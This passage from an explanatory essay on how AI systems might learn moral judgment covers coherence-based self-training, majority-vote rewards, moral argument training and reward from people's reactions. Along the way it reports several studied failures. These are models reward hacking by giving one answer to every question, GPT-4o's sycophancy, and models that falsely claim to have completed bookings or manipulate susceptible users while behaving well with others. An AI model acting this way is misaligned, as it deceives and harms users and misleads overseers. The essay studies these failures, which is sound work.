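In the middle row, the judgments are no better than coin tosses, so agreement among five of them is no evidence for the shared answer. In the top row, agreement is evidence against it. Olsson also proved the stronger result that even if the reports are independent and each has some credibility, no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

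The usual reply is that considered judgments have some credibility of their own. Under Baumberger and Brun's definition, a coherent position is in reflective equilibrium only if enough of its commitments are credible independently of how well they fit together. If moral judgments have this independent credibility, they belong in the bottom row of the table, and agreement among them can make them much more credible even if each starts with only a little.

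The reply needs a reason to think the judgments are credible. Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that nobody had given one, since a person's confidence in a moral belief doesn't show that the belief deserves it. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* answers that we have little choice but to use this method, because nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. That may be true, but having no alternative doesn't make the method reliable. McPherson (2015) argues in *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* that the method aims to describe our moral sensibilities and doesn't explain whether or how moral knowledge is possible.

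The reply is strongest for judgments that almost nobody would give up for the sake of a theory, such as the judgment that torturing babies is wrong. It is weaker for a learner's first reaction to a new kind of case, where ethics has few independent ways to check that reaction.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) questions whether language models ought to be coherent at all. People try to represent a single, coherent world, so a contradiction in their beliefs means they have made a mistake somewhere. A language model learns from text by people who contradict each other. If it endorses the doctor's lie in one conversation and condemns it in another, it may be representing that text accurately, and making it coherent would then mean choosing between the writers.

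### A model of the adjusting process

Critics have also called reflective equilibrium too vague to count as a method. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun answered them with a formal model in "Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise" (2021). Their agent has a set of *commitments*, which are sentences it accepts, and a *theory*, which is a set of principles. A fixed list of arguments determines which sentences follow from which. The agent tries to increase this score, shown here with the model's standard weights:

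achievement = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

*Account* measures how well the theory's consequences match the agent's current commitments. *Systematicity* is high when a few principles have many consequences. *Faithfulness* is high when the agent has kept its initial commitments. Each has a maximum of 1.

The agent starts with its initial commitments and picks the theory that scores best with them. It then holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that score best with it. It repeats these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. In the doctor example, the agent might first adopt the principle that deception is wrong, because it accounts for most of what the agent believes, and then drop its approval of kind lies.

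In small simulated examples, the process reached a stable end point, and the agent sometimes abandoned some of its initial commitments along the way, much as Rawls described. Agents with different initial commitments could reach different end points. A single agent could also have more than one possible end point, because it chose at random between options with equal scores. Beisbart, Betz and Brun showed that the method can be made precise, which was their aim. Their simulations can't show that it leads to the truth, because the model doesn't represent whether a commitment is true.

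Faithfulness is the only part of the score that ties the agent to where it began. Its formula is

faithfulness = 1 − (initial commitments dropped or reversed / number of issues)²

With seven issues and an initial commitment on each, reversing one commitment lowers faithfulness to 0.98, which reduces the agent's total score by only 0.002. Reversing all seven reduces it by 0.1. If the arguments suited the reversed position as well as the original one, the original's only advantage would be that 0.1. So the model gives initial commitments some weight of their own, as the reply to Olsson requires, but it gives the same weight to the initial commitments of the person who believes in random killing.

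### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues turned coherence into a training method for language models, which they call *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM). They gave a model a few thousand unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and had it find its own set of true-or-false labels. The score for a set of labels is

score = α × predictability − contradictions

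To calculate predictability, the program hides each label in turn, uses the model to estimate that label's probability given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. If four labels each have a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.42; if each has a probability of 0.5, it is −2.77. The second term is the number of contradictory pairs, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" both labelled true. The number α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

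Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the program searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable, repairs any contradictions this causes, and keeps the change if the score goes up. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a bad start.

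Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels they had found and compared them with models trained on labels from outside.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's choices) |
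| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct answers) |

People were right only about 60% of the time on the last task. The researchers also used the method to train a reward model without human labels, then used that model to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. When scored by a reward model for a more advanced Claude, this version did about as well overall as one trained on high-quality human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on maths and code.

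These gains are compatible with the symmetry argument because the score contains more than bare comparisons. Wen and colleagues give the example of four claims that rank honesty against lying and writing correct code against cheating on its tests. Preferring honesty and correct code is consistent, and so is preferring lying and cheating. The language model assigns the first set of labels a higher probability because of what it learned about the word "harmless" from human writing. This prior learning could even correct bad initial labels, since accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately when all of them were wrong.

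The method depends on its rule against contradictions and on what the model has already learned. Without this rule, the program almost always gave every claim the same label on the task about helpful replies. Identical labels are easy to predict from one another but useless. In another test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned connected the sun with good poetry. Moral considerations that people have rarely written about, perhaps including a dead man's wishes about the use of his voice, could be just as hard to find.

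The test of helpful replies treated the majority choice of four people as the correct answer, so the model's advantage over human labels means it came closer to a human majority. When the majority is mistaken about a verdict, this skill would lead the model to the wrong answer.

### When a good starting point is enough

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability according to the model. The model estimates the probability of the first answer, then of the second given the first, and so on. A set of answers with high coherence takes few bits to describe to someone who has the same model.

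The most coherent set of answers may differ from the set of most popular answers. In one example, 35% of people put mustard on burgers and 35% put ketchup on fries, while 30% use mayonnaise for each. The mayonnaise users use it for both, so that pair has a probability of 0.3. Mustard with ketchup has a probability of only 0.175, because only half of the people who put mustard on burgers put ketchup on fries. For moral verdicts, this means a coherent minority outlook can be more probable than a mixture of the most common opinions.

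Qiu and colleagues also prove a guarantee about accuracy. If N of the learner's answers have known correct labels, and it combines those labels with coherence in the way they recommend, then with probability 1 − δ

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

G is roughly twice the number of bits needed to describe all the correct answers using the model. With N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is about 67% if the correct answers take 50 bits, but there is no guarantee if they take 500. So coherence helps when the model already assigns the correct answers a high probability, and the guarantee weakens as that probability falls.

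The formula also contains N, the number of correct labels. Qiu and colleagues have only a conjecture about when coherence works without labels. For familiar moral cases, a developer could supply 2,000 verdicts that almost everyone accepts. But the theorem assumes that those cases are a random sample of the ones the learner will face, and this assumption fails when the learner faces new kinds of moral case. The researchers compare their theory with reflective equilibrium, which philosophers concluded also needs a good starting point.

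### Rewarding the majority answer

A cruder way to reward agreement is majority voting. The model answers the same question many times, the training program treats the most common answer as correct, and every answer that matches it gets a reward of 1. In *TTRL* (2025), Yuxin Zuo and colleagues trained a mathematical language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this way on problems from a difficult school competition, without an answer key. Its accuracy on those problems rose from about 13% to about 40%.

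Voting works well in mathematics partly because there are many ways to be wrong. The right answer can win the vote even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, as long as the mistakes are scattered over dozens of different numbers. A yes-or-no moral question has only one wrong answer. If the model answers yes to the widow in 60% of its attempts, yes will win nearly every large vote, and training will push that 60% toward 100%. If it started at 40%, training would push it toward 0%, whichever answer was right.

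The gains may not last even in mathematics. In 2025, Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues tested whether reasoning models can train themselves. Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority vote at first worked about as well as rewarding it for correct answers, but with longer training, accuracy suddenly collapsed. The model had learned to give the same final answer to every question, which made its votes unanimous and earned it a perfect reward. This is reward hacking, and Wen and colleagues saw the same failure when they removed the rule against contradictions.

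Even in the early gains, much of what looked like learning from agreement was probably training drawing out skills that this particular Qwen model already had. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained the same model on another set of maths problems. Its accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points with rewards for correct answers, 27.1 with majority-vote rewards, and 21.4 with random rewards. Other families of models gained little from random rewards.

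### Rewarding good moral arguments

A model can also evaluate reasons instead of counting verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, hoping that a model that learned to argue well about moral dilemmas would also judge them better.

The dilemmas came from four novels: *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A large language model extracted 185 conflicts between two duties and translated each into logical formulas. A logic program then kept the 156 in which a person could fulfil either duty but not both. Each dilemma appeared five times in the training set, each time with an instruction to argue from a different ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics.

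The learner was a small version of Google's Gemma 4. For each dilemma it wrote eight answers, and then the same model compared every pair of them for the quality of their arguments. There are 28 pairs, and it judged each pair in both orders. If it preferred a different answer when the order changed, the researchers counted a tie. They turned the results into a strength s for each answer with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that allows for ties:

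P(A beats B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + ν × exp(s(B))]

The number ν is greater than 1. If ν is 1.5, two equally strong answers each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. Training made the stronger answers more likely, after a correction for length.

The model was already a reasonable judge of arguments before training, so the reward wasn't arbitrary. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, it chose the one people preferred 78.5% of the time, excluding the third of pairs on which it had no stable preference. The researchers then tested the trained model's moral judgment on material from other sources.

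| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row shows a clear gain in consistency on dilemmas where the right choice is unclear. People find this kind of gain hard to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order of cases swayed professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

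The third row shows the results for *moral sycophancy*. The researchers showed the model the same quarrel from each side and counted how often it agreed with both. A sycophantic model would tell the widow that she may place the call and tell her sister-in-law, who objects, that the call is wrong. Training hardly changed how often this happened, but it made the model somewhat more likely to accept a questionable premise and slightly worse at fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to reach one from whatever premise is most readily available, usually the user's.

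The trained model also used "must" and "should" much more often in its writing, and "because" and "though" less. Its new steadiness didn't extend to judging other people's arguments. When the researchers used it as a judge again, it reversed its preference between two arguments in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%.

This kind of consistency was easy to get without training. With four well-chosen examples in the prompt, the original model changed its verdict after a swap only 2.1% of the time, and its moral sycophancy fell to 26.8%. But it then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

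The small model scored its own acceptance of framing. A larger model that checked the same answers also found an increase, of 4.3 percentage points, but it counted 54.3% of the original answers as accepting the framing, while the small model counted 5.2%. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than its size. The fable test has a fixed answer key, but it allows only one moral per fable and partly measures reading comprehension.

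De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only this one small model, once under each condition. In two variants, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, its verdicts again became steadier but its judgment didn't improve. This makes it less likely that the result was a fluke, though a larger model might behave differently. The reward was based on the quality of single arguments and didn't depend on how the model's verdicts compared across cases, so the experiment didn't test anything like a full reflective equilibrium. The model also always judged its own arguments, so the results don't show whether a separate, fixed judge would have taught it better.

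## Checking a judgment by what the action does to others

Having a model rate its own arguments doesn't show what happens to the people those arguments concern. If the company's program calls the mother, she may go to bed calm or sit by the front door waiting for her son. The learner's beliefs don't determine which happens, so the result could reveal a mistake that a check for coherence would miss. Harman and Quine doubted that observation can test moral claims as it tests scientific ones. Other philosophers think people regularly test moral claims by acting on them.

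### Moral judgments as hypotheses

The American philosopher John Dewey thought of a moral judgment as a hypothesis about what to do. Someone in a difficult situation imagines several actions and where each would lead, a process Dewey called "dramatic rehearsal" in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). She acts on the one that seems best and then finds out whether she can accept the results. If she can't, she has a reason to revise her judgment and perhaps the principle behind it. For Dewey, a principle such as honesty sums up what people have learned from earlier cases. They use it to decide what to look for in a new case, but the new case can show that the principle needs changing.

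In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), Dewey distinguished between calling something satisfying, which reports how a person feels about it, and calling it satisfactory, which is a claim about how it holds up once people understand its causes and further effects. The mother may find a call satisfying, but whether it is satisfactory also depends on how she sleeps, whether she asks for her son more often afterwards, and what the widow thinks of the arrangement after a month.

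Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who has developed Dewey's approach, studies what John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living". In a 1991 essay she treats Mill's life as one. His father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good, and trained him to work for social reform. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about, and realised that he wouldn't. He became depressed, and poetry later helped him recover. Anderson argues that this gave him evidence against Bentham's account of a good life. The theory implied that a life like Mill's would go well, and it went badly. The evidence is weak, though, because one man's depression could have many causes.

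In a 2014 lecture, Anderson applied the same approach to Britain's abolition of slavery. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833, and most enslaved people in the British Caribbean were fully free by 1838. Defenders of slavery had predicted that emancipation would bring violence and idleness. The transition was largely peaceful, and freed people worked, though many left the sugar estates to farm their own plots. Sugar production in Jamaica fell sharply, which a planter could call a failure and a family that had left an estate could call a success.

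So people couldn't judge emancipation by its results until they decided whose lives counted. Anderson gives a reason to distrust the planters' verdict. People with power can ignore complaints from those under them, so their moral beliefs easily become self-serving, and private reflection does little to correct them. Revolts, petitions and the testimony of formerly enslaved people made those complaints much harder to ignore. A test of the telephone calls would also need evidence from the people the calls affect. If the company ran the test alone, it might count every renewed subscription as a success.

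### How people learn from results

Psychologists have studied whether people's moral judgments change with the results of their actions. Cushman's account starts from two kinds of reinforcement learning. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action in each situation, like the table of numbers in the robot example, but doesn't record why the action is valuable. A *model-based* learner predicts where each action will lead and compares the outcomes. Cushman argues that people learn in both ways, and so attach moral value both to actions themselves and to their outcomes.

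A value attached to an action can persist when the action no longer has its usual effect. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will, under some conditions, keep pressing it when it is full. People show something similar with harm. Cushman and colleagues had participants act out violence, such as firing a fake gun at someone or banging a doll on a table. The participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, although they knew they weren't hurting anyone. Watching another person do the same things produced a smaller reaction, so imagining an injury doesn't by itself explain the aversion.

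This may also be why most people would divert a runaway trolley toward one person to save five, but wouldn't push someone in front of it. Pushing people has usually turned out badly, whereas flipping switches hasn't. If Cushman is right, this is one way intuitions come to mislead people in unusual cases, as Greene warned. A model-based learner can adjust to such a case if it predicts the effects correctly, but it still needs values for the outcomes. Cushman points out that such a learner could value nearby lives more than distant ones, or its reputation more than either.

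In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues asked whether people also learn in these two ways about whole strategies, such as following moral rules or weighing costs against benefits. Their 130 participants each made 125 decisions about a runaway wagon full of explosives and pathogens. If the wagon went left, it might explode in a city's reservoir and give about 100 people a disease that kills roughly 2% of those who catch it. If it went right, onto a closed track, it might kill a colleague working there. The researchers counted left as the rule option, because it respected the closure sign and the rule against killing, and right as the cost-benefit option, because it put fewer people at risk. On either track, the chance that the wagon would do no harm started at 50% and drifted between 25% and 75%.

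An unreliable computer sent the wagon the wrong way 30% of the time, which allowed the researchers to distinguish the two kinds of learning. Suppose a participant chooses the closed track, the computer sends the wagon to the reservoir, and nobody comes to harm. In the researchers' model, a good outcome counts as 1 and a bad one as −1. If all values start at zero and the learning rate is 0.5, a model-free learner raises the value of the cost-benefit option to 0.5, because that choice came before the good outcome. A model-based learner instead raises the value of the reservoir to 0.5, and then works out how likely each choice is to lead there:

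Cost-benefit option: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

Rule option: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

The model-free learner will tend to repeat its choice, and the model-based learner will tend to switch. The next table shows how often participants repeated their previous choice.

| How the wagon reached its track | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| As the participant directed | 90.2% | 87.0% |
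| Through a computer error | 88.6% | 88.7% |

The good outcome would have made purely model-free learners more likely to repeat their choice in both rows, and purely model-based learners less likely to repeat it after a computer error. The nearly equal figures in the second row fit a mixture in which these two tendencies cancel out. When the researchers fitted such a mixture to each person's choices, the model-based part had an average weight of 45%.

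The effects were small, since participants repeated their choice nearly nine times out of ten regardless of the outcome. They also saw the same two tracks every time, so, as Tahmasebi and colleagues acknowledge, some may have learned only about the tracks, or even which key to press, and nothing about moral strategies.

Varying the dilemmas makes that explanation less likely. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) ran four experiments in which 2,328 people faced a series of 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. For one randomly chosen group, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly, while the other group saw the reverse. In the first experiment, the share of cost-benefit choices rose from 51.8% to 68.2% in the first group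 and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% in the second.

The lesson carried over to decisions about real money. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity that promotes infecting healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research and one that supports conventional research. Participants who had seen cost-benefit choices succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, and the others gave it £86.73. In the last experiment, the researchers measured the effects about two hours later, in what looked like an unrelated study. The effects appeared among participants who seemed to have learned about strategies in general rather than particular acts.

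These experiments are good examples of people learning from consequences and applying the lesson to new moral cases without a teacher telling them which choices were right. But the researchers wrote the consequences and taught people opposite lessons by reversing them, so the experiments don't show which strategy works better in real life. Maier and colleagues propose that the reward is each person's own moral evaluation of the decision after seeing how it turned out. People could learn from the outcomes because they already had views about which outcomes were good.

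What people learn also depends on which outcomes they notice. In the experiments in *Selective Attention Can Bias Prosocial Learning From Consequences*, people who attended to how a decision had affected distant strangers favoured their own group less in later decisions. Attending to the effects on their own group could have the opposite result. In one version, which Spiteri and Lieder (2024) describe in *Selective attention can bias moral learning from consequences*, participants could give part of a company's extra profit to a malaria charity. Some read that their donation had saved ten children and that giving the whole sum would have saved ten more. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Lieder, reports that guided reflection on a decision's most significant consequences reduces this bias in attention. A reinforcement learner learns only from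 the effects that its designers measure, so the designers have to correct the bias.

### What an agent learns from refused offers

The philosopher Julia Haas has proposed teaching an agent fair dealing through the reactions of others. The grid world in *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, where an agent trades profit against fairness, draws on the *ultimatum game*. In this game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject offers they consider unfair, even though any offer is better than nothing.

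Suppose the players divide ten coins and the proposer can offer 5, 3 or 1. If the responder accepts these offers 100%, 80% and 20% of the time, the proposer keeps an average of 5 × 1 = 5 coins by offering 5, 7 × 0.8 = 5.6 by offering 3, and 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 by offering 1.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 coins | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 3 coins | 80% | 5.6 | 2.4 |
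| 1 coin | 20% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

An agent rewarded for the coins it keeps will learn to offer three. Nobody has to tell it that offering one coin is unfair, because the refusals make that offer unprofitable. But it has only learned what others will tolerate. If its partners were desperate for money and accepted one coin 80% of the time, that offer would earn it 7.2 coins on average and become the most profitable choice, although it would be no fairer than before.

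In *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022), agents played the ultimatum game with a simulated person and learned to adapt their behaviour to that person's emotional state. This ability could help an agent be considerate, but it could equally help it find out when someone is likely to accept a bad deal.

A designer can make the agent fairer by including the other player's coins in its reward:

reward = own coins + w × other player's coins

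The equal split now earns 5 + 5w on average, and offering three coins earns 5.6 + 2.4w. The equal split is better when 2.6w is greater than 0.6, or when w is above about 0.23. The agent can't learn this weight from refusals. The designer decided how much the other player matters by choosing it.

The same weight can also make an agent treat people very differently if they can't refuse. If w is 0.5, an agent facing the responder in the table earns a reward of 7.5 for the equal split, 6.8 for offering three coins and 1.9 for offering one, so it splits the coins equally. If the responder has to accept every offer, the rewards become 7.5, 8.5 and 9.5, so the agent offers one coin. It would share equally with someone who can't refuse only if w were greater than 1, meaning that it valued the other person's coins more than its own.

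People seem to have a weight of this kind too. Neuroscience News' *Juggling Morality While We Learn* reports an experiment in which participants learned which choices earned them money and which gave someone else electric shocks. A model that tracked money and shocks separately described their choices better than one that combined them into a single reward history. Participants differed a lot in how much the shocks mattered to them. They could all learn what their choices did to the other person and still disagree about how much money would justify a shock.

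### Rewards for other people's welfare and options

Researchers have put other people's interests into an agent's reward in several ways. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind penalized agents for having more or less than others, and tested them in games where short-term selfishness ruins a shared resource. In one game, apples grow back only if the players leave enough of them unpicked. The penalties helped groups of agents cooperate, though the designers again chose the size of the penalties.

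An agent might help others only because it gives up little by helping. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, tested this by making agents give up more to help, assuming that morally motivated behaviour should persist as the sacrifice grows. Agents whose reward included other agents' interests were less sensitive to the sacrifice than more self-interested agents. We would expect this from a weighted reward. If help is worth 10 points to the recipient, an agent that gives the recipient's points a weight of 0.3 will give up to 3 of its own points to help, and an agent with a weight of 0.8 will give up to 8. The test can measure how strongly an agent's behaviour favours others, but it can't establish how strongly the agent should favour them.

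A reward can include another person's welfare only if there is some way to measure it, and in a new case nobody may have one. Tim Franzmeyer, Mateusz Malinowski and João Henriques tried to avoid this problem in 2021 by rewarding an agent, the helper, for increasing other agents' options. One version counts how many states another agent can reach within a certain number of steps. If opening a door raises that number from 6 to 14, the helper gets a reward for opening it, even though it doesn't know where the other agent wants to go. In simple simulated environments, helpers trained this way did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

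Evan Ellis and colleagues (2025) later applied a related idea to language models. They trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a comparison assistant 78% of the time. Another 2025 paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, found that when several people share an environment, an assistant that increases one person's influence can reduce another's.

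The telephone service could do this as well. It gives the widow an option she didn't have before, but the mother loses the chance to decide whether to believe a recording. Counting options would require deciding whose options matter and which ones. The mother also has more options in some sense if she can choose between ten fake conversations with her son, but that may not benefit her.

### When people's reactions are the reward

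The simplest way to learn what an action does to people is to ask them. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a company can turn those responses into a reward. OpenAI did this in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them so readily that the company soon withdrew it. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

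OpenAI says in its longer account that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, including the additional reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. According to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.5 on user reactions, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If user reactions have a weight of 0.5, the honest answer wins by 0.95 to 0.85. If the weight is 1, the flattering answer wins by 1.3 to 1.2. Changing only the weight can therefore change which answer the model learns to give.

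*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that before the release, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users in a trial liked it. OpenAI therefore used similar evidence to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. A separate measure, such as whether users made better decisions after asking for advice, might have exposed the problem.

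In "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence" (*Science*, 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues studied how such flattery affects moral judgment. They found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In their experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. These people also rated the model's answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

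A reward based on these users' ratings would have encouraged the behaviour that made their conflicts worse, partly because the other person in the quarrel didn't rate the answers. Similarly, the widow might give a high rating to an answer that approves of the call, and the mother would never get to rate it.

Part of the problem is that raters often judge an answer before they know its effects. *RLHS* (2025), by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, addresses this with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In one of the paper's settings, a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a product has a feature he needs. A confident "yes" pleases him at once, even if it is false. When models learned from immediate ratings, customers were more satisfied but benefited less. With hindsight simulation, the person or model giving the rating first sees what happened after the conversation, including whether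 the purchase met the customer's needs.

Suppose a chatbot doesn't know whether a product has a feature the customer wants, and only 30% of such products do. Customers might immediately rate "yes" at 0.9 and "I don't know, so please check the description" at 0.5. If a good purchase is later rated 1 and a bad one 0, "yes" averages 0.3. The honest answer might average 0.7, because some customers check and choose better, so the delayed ratings would favor it even though the immediate ratings favored "yes".

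Liang and colleagues found that hindsight feedback reduced the gap between satisfaction and actual benefit, including in a study with human participants. In training, a language model could simulate the consequences, so nobody had to wait for real purchases. This works well when the simulator has accurate information about whether the product has the feature. Simulating the mother's next six months would require information about how people with dementia respond to repeated calls from a dead relative, which is one of the things the widow wants to find out.

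### Objections to using effects as a check

Knowing all of an action's effects isn't enough to tell whether it was right, which is why the two nurses could agree that the mother was calmer and still disagree about the call. Someone has to judge how good or bad the effects are, and if that judgment is wrong, the reward will be wrong however accurately the company measures the effects.

Dewey's best reply is that people can test their evaluations too. The widow may believe that comfort matters more than truth, but after a month of listening to an imitation of her husband, she may find that she can no longer defend what she is doing. Her change of mind is some evidence against her earlier belief, because she now knows much better what the arrangement involves. It isn't conclusive, since people can also get used to things they would be right to object to. But almost everyone would count it against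 the calls if they left the mother terrified every night, so effects can rule out some answers without settling how to rank the rest.

Some wrongs seem to harm nobody. A night carer might read the mother's private letters out of curiosity, and the mother might never find out or have anything in her life change as a result. A reward based on observed effects would not penalize this, although most people would say the carer had wronged her.

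One reply is to assess the policy instead of the single act. Suppose a carer gains 0.1 points from reading a patient's letters, and in one case out of 200 the patient finds out and loses 50 points. The policy then averages 0.1 − 50/200, or −0.15, so a learner with enough experience would avoid it even though 199 acts out of 200 do no visible damage. But if better concealment reduces discovery to one case in 1,000, the average becomes 0.1 − 0.05, or +0.05. The learner would then be rewarded on average for reading letters secretly, which the objector did not want.

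A bolder reply is that an act with no bad effects may not be wrong. Cushman describes research in which people went on condemning consensual incest between siblings even after accepting that it harmed nobody. Their reaction could be a learned aversion to the act that persists without its usual effects, like the aversion to firing a fake gun. The reply is a fair challenge to some condemnations, but it is less convincing for the letters, because there we can identify the wrong, which is that the carer took something that was the mother's to share. An evaluation has to include her interest in privacy, whether or not she feels the loss.

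Other victims can't respond, or can't respond in a way that shows what is wrong. The mother can't object to a deception she doesn't detect. Infants and animals can't answer questions about what was done to them, and people not yet born can't protest. A learner that relies on complaints would treat them all like the responder who has to accept every offer.

Caregivers have partly solved this problem for pain. The Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia scale, published in 2003, gives 0 to 2 points for each of five signs: breathing, sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily someone can console the patient. A learner could use such signs without the patient having to say anything. It could also give weight to what the mother said she wanted before her illness, or have someone represent her interests. These methods are good at detecting distress but much worse at detecting a wrong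 that causes none. The dead son has no reactions to observe, so whether the call wrongs him depends entirely on views about what the living owe the dead.

Effects may also come too late to guide learning. If a program discounts rewards by 10% a day, a 10-point harm that appears after 30 days counts for only 10 × 0.9³⁰, or about 0.42 points, so half a point of comfort today would outweigh it. With a discount of 0.1% a day, the same harm would count for about 9.7 points. A smaller discount can therefore prevent extreme short-sightedness, but it won't help if training ends before the harm appears.

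A better answer is to use early signs of the later result, as the robot on the grid did when it learned to value the square next to the charger because that square led to a reward. If earlier studies had shown that patients who start waiting at the door usually become more distressed over the following months, the program could treat the waiting as a bad sign on the first evening. This works only if someone has followed enough similar patients for long enough to establish the link. For a new kind of case, the prediction is a guess based on other cases, and the delayed result is still the real test.

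The hardest problem is that the learner can influence the reaction it is scored on, because a person's opinions and moods can change during a conversation. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 by training language models on feedback from simulated users. Some models learned to claim falsely that they had completed a booking, or to encourage a user's harmful habits. When only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else, so an average over all users could easily hide the manipulation.

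Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a partial remedy in 2022. Designers identify something the learner shouldn't manipulate, such as a person's preferences, and calculate the reward as if the learner's actions had left it unchanged. The company might, for instance, score the calls by what the mother would have wanted before the program made her depend on them. This removes the incentive to change her preferences, but it requires a reliable estimate of how she would have reacted without that influence. It could also disregard changes that people would welcome, such as those that come from good advice.

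A simpler safeguard is to collect evidence that the learner can't easily affect. A nurse who doesn't know which patients receive calls could record sleep, appetite and signs of fear, and someone else could then compare the patients who get calls with similar patients who don't. If the mother says she is happy during every call but eats less and sleeps badly, the company has a reason to stop.

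## Applying reasoning learned on other tasks to moral questions

A record of the mother's sleep and appetite can reveal harm, but someone still has to turn it into a score for the call. Another proposal avoids moral scores. Developers would train a program on tasks with reliable rewards, such as mathematics, programming and predicting events, and then have it apply the reasoning it learned to the widow's question. In the *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*, Railton asked whether the learning methods that succeeded in games and language might also succeed at "identifying moral issues in situations".

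Nobody can score a new moral case, so the proposal relies on rewards in some cases improving performance in others, as they did with unfamiliar backgammon positions. A program that reasons well can better predict how the mother will respond and detect conflicts among its own reasons. The dispute is over whether better reasoning would also improve the program's values, such as how much weight it gives to honesty when a lie would comfort someone.

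### Moral learning without a moral faculty

Railton thinks children learn morality in roughly this way, and he compares it to learning a language. Many researchers once thought that children must be born with a grammar module, because they seemed to hear too little speech to learn grammar. Railton replies that infants hear a great deal of speech and constantly form expectations about what comes next. Programs that learn to predict text have also picked up grammar without anyone programming the rules.

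Infants depend on adults, so they need to predict what adults will do. A child predicts people better if she represents what they want and believe instead of assuming that they share her point of view. She also benefits from knowing how an adult treats others, since an adult who favours her today may favour someone else tomorrow. A child who has learned this already has much of what moral judgment requires, including a grasp of other people's interests, intentions and trustworthiness.

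This learning requires some initial trust, because an infant who refused to trust her eyes or her parents until she had proof that they were reliable could never gather that proof. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), Railton therefore supposes that children start out curious, trusting and cooperative, and that experience can later adjust how much they trust and cooperate.

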